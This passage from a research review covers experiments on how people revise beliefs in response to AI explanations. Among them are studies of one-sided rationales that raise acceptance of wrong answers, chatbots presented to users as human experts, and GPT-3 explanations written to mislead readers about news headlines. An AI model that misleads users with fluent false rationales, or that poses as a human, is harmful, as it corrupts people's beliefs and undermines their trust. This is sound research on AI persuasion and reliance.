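Careless answers could also have raised the averages. The researchers excluded responses in which participants marked too few statements to remove the contradiction, but they kept those in which participants marked too many and counted them as non-minimal. The sentences were awkward enough to cause some mistakes ("If classroom kindness occurs, then classroom kindness makes Jocko like Kristen"). A control group that saw the same lists with a new fact that contradicted nothing would have shown how many statements people change when they have no reason to. If all the unclassified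 responses had been minimal, the non-minimal share would have been 59%.

Some of the surprising facts also ruled out one possible repair. Participants read that Maria's temperature did not rise "during her morning fever", so they could hardly deny that she had a fever. In the double-failure problems, denying such a fact would have restored consistency with a single change, but phrases such as "despite his classroom kindness" made that difficult.

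Finally, the statistical tests pool all the responses, although each participant gave up to nine. Someone who likes to rewrite everything will do so repeatedly. The p-value in the first experiment is about 10⁻⁵⁰, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if people had no preference. With one result from each of 62 people, an exact version of the test could not give a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, even if they all agreed. Pooling doesn't change the percentages, but it makes them look far more certain than a sample of this size can justify.

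Together, the three experiments show that most people who receive a believable exception to a rule revise the rule, and that many change their beliefs about more than one specific case. The experiments do not show that people abandon beliefs unrelated to the explanation.

### Robots that correct a map

Several years earlier, in 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues had published two studies of model reconciliation that tested explanations from a robot but measured something else. Both simulated a search-and-rescue mission like Kambhampati's, in a building where rubble had blocked some corridors and collapsed walls had opened others.

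In the first study, people played the robot. They saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one, and marked corrections on the outdated map to justify 12 routes. Twelve participants had to make sure the teammate could see that each route was possible and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others had to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly produced the shortest complete explanation, the kind the algorithm looks for. People can evidently construct such explanations, but they favored them only when asked to be brief.

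Some participants shortened the explanation further by relying on the teammate to revise their own beliefs. If the robot had already driven through a corridor that the teammate believed was blocked, these participants didn't mention that the corridor was clear, because the teammate could work that out. They were predicting how the teammate's beliefs would change and adjusting the explanation accordingly, as a human-aware AI would have to do.

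In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw a possibly outdated map and the robot's proposed route, and judged whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. Those who asked for one usually judged the route correctly. At the end, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

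*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) used results from the same game to study when people want an explanation. About a third of the time, participants asked for one even when the robot's route was already the best on their own map and so contradicted nothing they believed. The researchers attribute this to the cautious play that the scoring encouraged and to the effort of working out the best route. The robot could avoid explaining by doing what the commander expected, but this raised the cost of its route. On average, its best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while routes that fitted the commander's map had a cost of 16 and needed none.

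These studies show that people can use a correction to judge a plan, but they provide little evidence about how people revise their beliefs. Every correction was true, and participants had no particular reason to doubt any of them. The robot also had exact information about which map each participant had. Nobody asked participants what else they now believed about the building, so the researchers would have missed any larger change in their beliefs.

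A later study, *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), tested whether people could apply an explanation to a new case. Participants saw a plan for a team of robots, an alternative plan, and an explanation of why the alternative would fail, such as that one robot could not rescue a victim without help from another. They then judged whether a third plan was feasible. This comes closer to measuring a revised belief, because participants had to apply what they had learned about the robots to a new plan.

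### A self-driving car that explains its stops

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to covering the whole sequence of surprise, AI explanation and revision. Software installed in a real self-driving car displayed the type of situation the planning system had detected, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". An experienced safety driver tested it on a closed course and a private lot.

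At one spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The display showed a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place again. It was stopping because it falsely detected a vehicle, as the display had shown.

The driver's beliefs also changed in a test with a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the displayed probability of a cyclist stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and became more cautious, switching on self-driving at lower speeds even though the car had not yet made a visible mistake. A later analysis showed that the planning system had been ignoring the cyclist and that a separate safety system had stopped the car. This is only one driver's behavior, but it shows a person using an AI's explanation to revise an expectation about future events.

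The researchers then showed videos of three such events to 120 people online. One group saw the car's explanation. The control group read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.37 in the group that saw the car's explanation and 5.46 in the control group.

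Because it had a control group, this experiment is better evidence for the effect of an AI's explanation than the experiments with Maria and Tom. But the average rating of 3.37 was only a little below the midpoint of 4, and the ratings varied widely, so many people probably still half believed the driver. Participants rated the driver's belief rather than their own, and they did not rate it before the explanation. Kenny and colleagues chose not to ask about the correct belief because the explanation had practically stated it. The ratings therefore show that people moved away from the wrong answer, but not what they believed instead or whether they began to doubt the car's other detections.

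The researchers left a fourth event out of the main results because further analysis showed that the displayed explanation did not give the real cause of the braking. People who saw that explanation also agreed less with the driver than the control group did, so a fall in agreement can show that an explanation was persuasive but not that it was correct.

An AI's explanations can also affect more than one belief at a time. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied explanations of how particular features influence an AI's predictions. Laypeople made decisions in an investment game, and real estate experts estimated apartment prices. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, the explanations significantly altered how users processed information. A study that recorded only whether people accepted a prediction could miss this change.

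### An experiment that measures every belief

None of these studies varies the explainer and the explanation while also tracking the user's other beliefs. A fairly simple experiment could do this. It would start with rules that participants already believe, which researchers could find by asking them beforehand. Participants would rate each belief from 0 to 100 at the start, after the surprising fact, and after the explanation. The middle rating is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the surprise. Some participants should skip that rating, since repeated questions may make people think harder.

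Half of the participants would be told that the explanations came from an AI, and the other half that the same explanations came from a human expert. Participants should base their trust on the source's track record, not on an assurance that it is reliable. For example, they could first watch the source answer ten questions with known answers and get either nine or six right. They would also rate the source's reliability before and after the explanation, because an implausible explanation may lower trust even when people accept it.

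The explanations should lead participants to revise different beliefs. Charlie, for example, might be described as worried but sleep well. Some participants would read that he has a coping strategy that prevents insomnia. Others would read that he was joking when he said he was worried, which rejects the fact but keeps the rule. A third group would get a remark of similar length that explains nothing, and a fourth would get no remark. Some explanations should be false in a way that participants could detect. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a fluent rationale may increase acceptance of a recommendation without faithfully identifying its basis.

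The most informative questions would be about Diana, whom the explanation does not mention. Participants would say whether she has insomnia, then answer again after learning that she has no coping strategy. For those who accepted that Charlie has a coping strategy, the two answers together would show whether and how they revised the rule.

| What the person did with the rule | Does Diana have insomnia? | And if she has no coping strategy? |
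|---|---|---|
| Suspended it for Charlie only | Yes | Yes |
| Narrowed it to people without a coping strategy | Unsure | Yes |
| Gave it up | Unsure | Unsure |

The coding in the first two experiments by Vasileiou and colleagues puts all three of these people in the same category. But Diana's worry would explain her tiredness only to the first person. The second would also need to be told that she has no coping strategy, and the third would need a new reason to believe that worry causes insomnia. A few questions about unrelated beliefs would show whether people had started to doubt everything they had read.

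Such an experiment would need more than 60 people. If ratings of Diana's insomnia had a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two groups would take about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Two sources and two levels of trust make four groups, or about 400 people, if each person sees every kind of explanation in different stories. The analysis would also have to treat answers from the same person as related.

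The researchers could extend the experiment to a conversation by borrowing a method from Tang and colleagues. In their study of an AI assistant that argued about a venue, participants re-ranked four views of the venue after every round, so the rankings could show gradual changes as well as reversals. Mirsky and colleagues recommend checking whether what people learn from an AI system lasts beyond the session, so the researchers could ask about Diana again a week later without repeating the explanation. Some participants may remember that Charlie sleeps well but forget why, and their answers would show whether they still hold the revised rule without remembering the explanation that led them to it.

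## Experiments on explanations attached to an AI's answer

Most experiments on AI explanations are simpler than the one just outlined. Participants see a question and an AI's answer, and some also see an explanation. All participants then accept or reject the answer, and the researchers know whether it was correct.

### Acceptance and discrimination

Discrimination is the share of correct answers that users accept minus the share of incorrect answers that they accept. If users without explanations accept 60% of an AI's correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, their discrimination is 20 percentage points. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 60%, users accept more answers but are no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If explanations instead raise them to 80% and 75%, they are even more convincing, but discrimination falls to 5 points.

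Accuracy, the share of judgments that users get right, can also be misleading, because it depends on how often the AI is right. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be 90% accurate with no discrimination. Researchers can avoid this by making half of the AI's answers wrong. Accuracy then equals 50% plus half of the discrimination, so the two measures rise and fall together. But participants are then judging an AI much less accurate than the ones people normally use.

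Early research asked whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2021 and found, according to Palod and colleagues, that explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely produce the hoped-for improvement in joint performance. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) describe Fok and Weld as arguing that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer.

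Much of that earlier work concerned AI systems that explained a prediction by highlighting the data behind it. Language models write explanations in prose that can be just as fluent when the model is wrong.

### Arguing for one side or both

The experiment by Palod and colleagues compares several kinds of explanation that users of language models now meet. The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

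- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that R1 writes before it answers.
- A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial systems display.
- A fourth saw a one-sided explanation. A different model wrote it afterward, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
- The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

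| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the figures Palod and colleagues report, people told correct answers from incorrect ones practically as well with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation. This doesn't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved that ability. The two-sided explanation and the summary each led people to accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones than the answer alone did, though the summary did so by smaller margins. Palod and colleagues describe only the two-sided explanation as doing both.

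A similar problem affects their claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups.

People who saw the trace did accept more answers than those who saw the two-sided explanation, 64.5% compared with 57.3%. People who saw no explanation also accepted 57.3%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people still accepted correct and incorrect answers at the rates seen in the experiment, those with the trace would be right in 72% of their judgments and those with the two-sided explanation in 66%. But the two-sided explanation would be safer where accepting a wrong answer does serious harm, as with a drug dose.

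The statistical tests in the paper's appendix leave much of this uncertain. They compare the two-sided group with each of the others. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the trace group's (p = 0.93), and it was higher than that of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). However, the appendix also gives a simpler confidence interval for the second difference, from −2.6 to +17.0 percentage points, which includes zero. The effect of seeing both sides on discrimination could be anything from about −5 to +34 points. The trace's effect is just as uncertain, so a larger study could easily change the ranking of the five groups.

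The better-supported result is that people were more likely to accept an incorrect answer with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one. The odds were 1.7 times as high (p = 0.017), although a simpler estimate of the effect has an interval that just includes zero. Arguing only for an answer can reasonably be expected to make people accept more wrong answers than arguing both sides, but this experiment is too small to estimate reliably how many more.

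Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model and had no connection with how R1 had reached its answers. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (56% of the time, against 67%). People's sense that they understand the AI's reasoning is therefore a poor sign of whether they have judged its answer well.

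### Whether users can check the explanation

An explanation can help users tell correct answers from wrong ones only if explanations of wrong answers differ from those of correct answers in a way that the user can notice. For example, a user who can follow a calculation can notice a faulty step in it, but to other users the faulty calculation looks as plausible as a correct one.

Before participants saw each answer, Palod and colleagues asked them whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how accurately the participants judged the AI's answer.

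| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best without any explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Everyone else was more accurate with every kind of explanation than with none. The two-sided explanation did best among people who thought they might solve the problem and worst among those who said they knew the solution, perhaps because it gave them reasons to doubt a correct answer. These subgroups are small, however. Based on the percentages, the 61.5% figure comes from only about 13 judgments.

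In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of adding explanations and links to sources to an AI's answers. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance, and varied whether each came with an explanation, three links that participants could open, both or neither.

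| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discrimination was negative without links, meaning people accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible from the start.

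The explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Acceptance rose more for correct answers, which improved discrimination by about 6 points, but with this many participants a change that small could easily be due to chance. The links improved discrimination by 16 points, and Kim and colleagues found that the links' effect on acceptance differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers. People accepted more wrong answers when they saw both an explanation and the links than when they saw only the links.

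The links probably helped because they let people check the answer against something other than the AI's own words. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful generally. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant, and misleading or invented sources would presumably not help.

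Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Anyone who compared the two figures could have seen that the answer was wrong. People still accepted the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions deliberately, so the two sets of explanations concerned different questions, which may account for part of the difference.

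An explanation may also make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta's correct answers came without links, participants wanted to ask one 71% of the time if there was no explanation and 28% of the time if there was. For wrong answers, the figures were 65% and 28%. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

The format of an explanation can affect how easily people check it. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people reasoning from the model GPT-5 in six formats and asked them to find errors, some of which the researchers had planted. In a plain step-by-step trace, people located the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the traces that had none. A format that first sets out a plan and then carries it out was the favorite of more people, but participants using it located only 57.1% of the errors and reported an error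 in 19.2% of the traces that had none.

Each of these percentages comes from roughly 25 judgments, so the difference in false alarms is probably two people against five. The difference in finding errors is larger and harder to dismiss. In both cases, though, participants knew there might be an error and that their task was to look for it, whereas users of an ordinary assistant aren't prompted to look for errors.

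Step-by-step text isn't always easy to follow either. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each with a different kind of trace. People found raw traces from DeepSeek R1 more demanding and frustrating than summaries of them, explanations written afterward, or traces a program had generated to be correct. This fits the low ratings Palod and colleagues' participants gave to R1's traces. Lim and colleagues' traces were much shorter, averaging about four steps.

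A user who can check an explanation may also be able to correct the AI. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who judged an answer to be wrong pointed out the faulty step. The researchers measured how accurately people judged the original answer and how often their feedback led the AI to a correct one. The second measure is a stricter test of understanding, since a person can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason.

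### What users thought beforehand

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) recorded a full set of participants' own answers before they saw the AI's. Participants used grades, family background and other data to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction and made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw which facts had mattered most to the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting in the data, a bar chart or a written text.

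This is closer to Alice's situation, because the AI sometimes contradicted what a person had just concluded. When it did, people changed their prediction 43% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done about as well by always following it.

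Participants often barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's prediction and any explanation that came with it. In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the clearly wrong option. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's initial choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. They apparently pay most attention to an explanation when it accounts for something they did not expect.

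People who took longer over their own prediction were less likely to abandon it. Spillner and colleagues estimate that each doubling of that time reduced the odds of switching by about 18%. Slower predictions were no more accurate than quick ones, so the extra time was not a good reason to keep them. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about in detail. Asking users for their own answer first may therefore protect them from some of the AI's mistakes but also make them less likely to correct their own.

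The effect of a written explanation depended on whether people had experience with AI. The table gives the share of predictions that people changed when the AI disagreed with them.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all conditions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 |
| AI experience, all conditions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 |
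| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |

People with no experience of AI who read the text followed the AI about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. People with experience were more skeptical of the text and better at telling when to follow the AI. But experience did not help them with the bar charts, where they switched more often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis or test these differences for significance. The AI was wrong in only four of the 15 cases, so the figures for its mistakes are based on few judgments. Experience with AI is also different from expertise in the subject, and participants' self-rated knowledge of the subject had no significant effect on switching.

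### Length and wording

A user who cannot check an explanation may judge it by how it looks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read language models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most of the questions were too hard for participants to answer themselves. The researchers also measured each model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't see.

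People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than these readers did. It therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, so that an uncertain answer came with words such as "I am not sure", people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They did not need to know anything about the subject to benefit. This approach depends on having a good measure of the model's confidence,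 and it would not help when the model is confident but wrong.

The format of an explanation can matter even when its content stays the same. The three kinds of explanation in Spillner and colleagues' study all conveyed which facts had influenced the AI. The researchers estimated that the odds of people switching to the AI's prediction were 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, though this figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to 22. The estimate for a bar chart was 4.9 times. Highlighting had no significant effect. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers also tested the text and the bar chart in a later round with a different AI.

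Longer explanations do not always inspire more confidence. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which is what BDI stands for. In his example, an agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card so that it can use the office kitchen. Asked why, it can give a full explanation with six parts:

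- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A colleague's card is available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, is out.
- It prefers using its own card to using someone else's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*. This explanation needs only two of the six parts: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use that card.

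Winikoff tested both kinds of explanation on descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. He analyzed answers from 104 people, who saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, it was significantly lower, between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. With no explanation, it was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone.

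Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, however, people who read the full explanation were significantly less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff excluded 27 participants whose answers to a short trust question and a longer set of trust questions were inconsistent, and it is hard to know how this affected the results.

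The experiment cannot show whether contrastive explanations help users tell good decisions from bad ones. Winikoff treated both systems as trustworthy and counted higher trust as a benefit, so participants had no bad decisions to catch. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of focus, because the contrastive explanations were both shorter and more focused.

His results seem to conflict with those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants became more confident when explanations were longer. The difference in tasks may explain this, though neither experiment tested it. People who cannot answer an exam question may take a long explanation as a sign of knowledge, whereas most people can see that much of a long explanation about making pancakes is irrelevant.

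A contrastive explanation also has to address the alternative the user had in mind. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered why it had not tossed the pancake instead. People preferred the full explanation, which included the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests they may never have expected the robot to toss it, and he recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

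Alice's question about Charlie has the same ambiguity. If she is asking why he sleeps well instead of badly, the coping strategy is an answer. If she is asking why he sleeps well and Diana does not, the coping strategy is an answer only if Diana doesn't have one.

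## Experiments on trust in the source and on false explanations

Users who cannot check an explanation can still judge it by its source. Alice may accept a poor explanation from an assistant she thinks is usually right, or reject a good one from an assistant she distrusts. Some researchers have tested the influence of the source by giving people the same words from different sources. Others have tested the influence of the content by having an AI system give people both true and false explanations.

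### Who stated the rule

In 2012, the psychologists Ann Wolf, Susann Rieger and Markus Knauff varied the source of the statements in a task similar to the one about John's diet. In an example Byrne gives, participants read that if Chris goes to work, he will take the car, and that Chris does not take the car. They then learn for certain that Chris goes to work, so at least one of the earlier statements must be wrong, and they indicate which of the two they now believe more. Some of the speakers had jobs that people tend to trust, such as firefighter or pilot, while others were used-car salesmen or real-estate agents.

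Participants believed the rule significantly less when it came from a speaker with a less trusted job. So which belief people give up depends partly on where they got it. After a surprise, Alice may keep her rule about worry if she learned it from a doctor, but drop it if she read it in a magazine. An AI system that records what she believes but not where she learned it would not account for this difference.

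The experiment also suggests a limit to the finding that people blame rules. In another version of the task, participants learned for certain that Chris does *not* take the car, and they compared the rule with the claim that he goes to work. Participants believed the rule less in this version, even though all three statements were the same as before. The diet problem has the same form, so experiments that use it may overstate how readily people give up rules in general. Wolf and colleagues think both results fit the theory that people treat a rule as a probability, in this case the probability that Chris drives if he goes to work.

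### The same words under different labels

If people judge an argument by its source, they should respond differently to the same text depending on whether they think a person or an AI wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that people in Nepal should keep fearing snakes because this fear has saved many lives in the past. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

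| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. People were therefore better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when they thought an AI had written them. Those who saw the AI label rated sound comments about 1.3 points higher than fallacious ones, while those who saw the human label rated them only about half a point higher.

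The human labels seem to have made people more lenient, rather than the AI label making them more careful, because people who saw no label were just as strict as those who saw the AI label. Participants who saw a label naming a human as the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they thought less about the comments. It is still odd that people were so strict without a label, since many of them presumably assumed that a person had written the comments.

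In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured changes of opinion instead. In 2024, they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. The messages shifted support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the true difference could be anything from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. The AI label and no label produced almost the same shift. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Among older participants, however, the shift was about 3 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label.

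The two experiments are compatible. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, which made them more like the sound comments in the other experiment, for which the labels also made little difference. People may overlook faults in an argument when they think a person wrote it, and a good argument has fewer faults to overlook.

The evidence on health messages is mixed. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-written health dialogues. Those who recognized that an AI was involved rated the dialogues' credibility at 4.11 on average, and those who thought both speakers were human rated it at 4.18. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes work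 by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

Labels have a clearer effect for images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling an AI-generated image lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in the claim the image implied. This response is reasonable, because a picture of an event is evidence that it happened only if a camera took it, whereas an argument can be sound no matter who wrote it.

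### Chatbots presented as people

An earlier study found that conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this depends on people knowing that they are talking to an AI. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim that they believed, then discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert".

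Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims, with no significant difference between the labels. The deception only partly worked, since 45% of the "expert" group later described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. The labels still made no significant difference when the researchers excluded people who suspected an AI. Boissin said in an interview for Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025) that the source could still matter in other settings. Her team plans to test an AI that participants have reason to distrust.

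Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference between labelling the chatbot as an AI and labelling it as a human. Their 554 participants in Britain and the United States believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Most debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group chatted with the model about the fire department. The human label worked better, although the researchers had expected the opposite because people may feel less judged by a machine.

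| Conversation | Average change in confidence (points) | Believers who ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| About the fire department | +0.8 | Under 1% |
| Debate with an "AI" | −7.1 | 12% |
| Debate with a "human" | −12.9 | 18% |

The difference of almost 6 points between the labels was significant, but the difference between 12% and 18% was not. Participants also rated the "human" as more neutral than the "AI". In a statistical analysis, this difference in ratings accounted for 3.9 of the 6 points. But participants gave these ratings after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may look back on their partner as fair.

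Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become more wary of chatbots, especially on questions of health. The two studies also labelled the human source differently. One used the label "expert", which implies knowledge of the subject, whereas Ballot and colleagues described the human as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. These people have no special knowledge of medicine and no obvious stake in the argument.

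Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who debated a "human". They acknowledge that this may have left the people who are easiest to influence. They did not screen the AI group in a comparable way, so the exclusions could have exaggerated the effect of the label. Finding out why the results differ would require a study that uses both topics and both kinds of human label.

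### Accuracy and bias

Knowing that a source is an AI does not tell people how accurate it is or whether it is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of a warning about bias. The participants were 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some question, for example by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed the question with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, half of them read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party.

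Without a warning, people's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, 28% less, and by 0.93 after a milder one. Another group read only that AI models have biases that their developers try to correct. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with this general notice, so people evidently cared which side the AI favored.

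People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more in their conversations with ChatGPT than people who read no warning. This fits Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance, since a listener who distrusts a speaker has more reason to examine what the speaker says. ChatGPT still persuaded them about three-quarters as much as people who read no warning.

In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine plan to vary the stated accuracy of AI and human sources. The main experiment has no results yet, and they have completed only a preliminary round with 100 people to choose 28 general-knowledge statements. In the main experiment, 180 participants will judge whether each statement is true and rate their confidence. They will then see conflicting answers from an AI and a human and choose which one they agree with. One group will be told that the AI is more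 accurate, another that the human is, and a third will be told nothing about accuracy.

If people care only about accuracy, they should side with a more accurate AI as often as with a human who is just as accurate as that AI. Because the answers are "true" and "false", one of the two sources will always agree with the participant's first answer. The experiment will therefore show when people change their answers, but not how they respond when every source contradicts them. It also tests answers without explanations.

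### Explanations of wrong verdicts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied the effects of false explanations. They showed each of 589 Americans 20 news headlines, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read an AI's verdict on it and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. For 300 participants, each verdict came with an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The others saw only the verdict.

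| Effect on belief in the headline | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Extra effect of explaining the wrong verdict | +0.32 | −0.72 |

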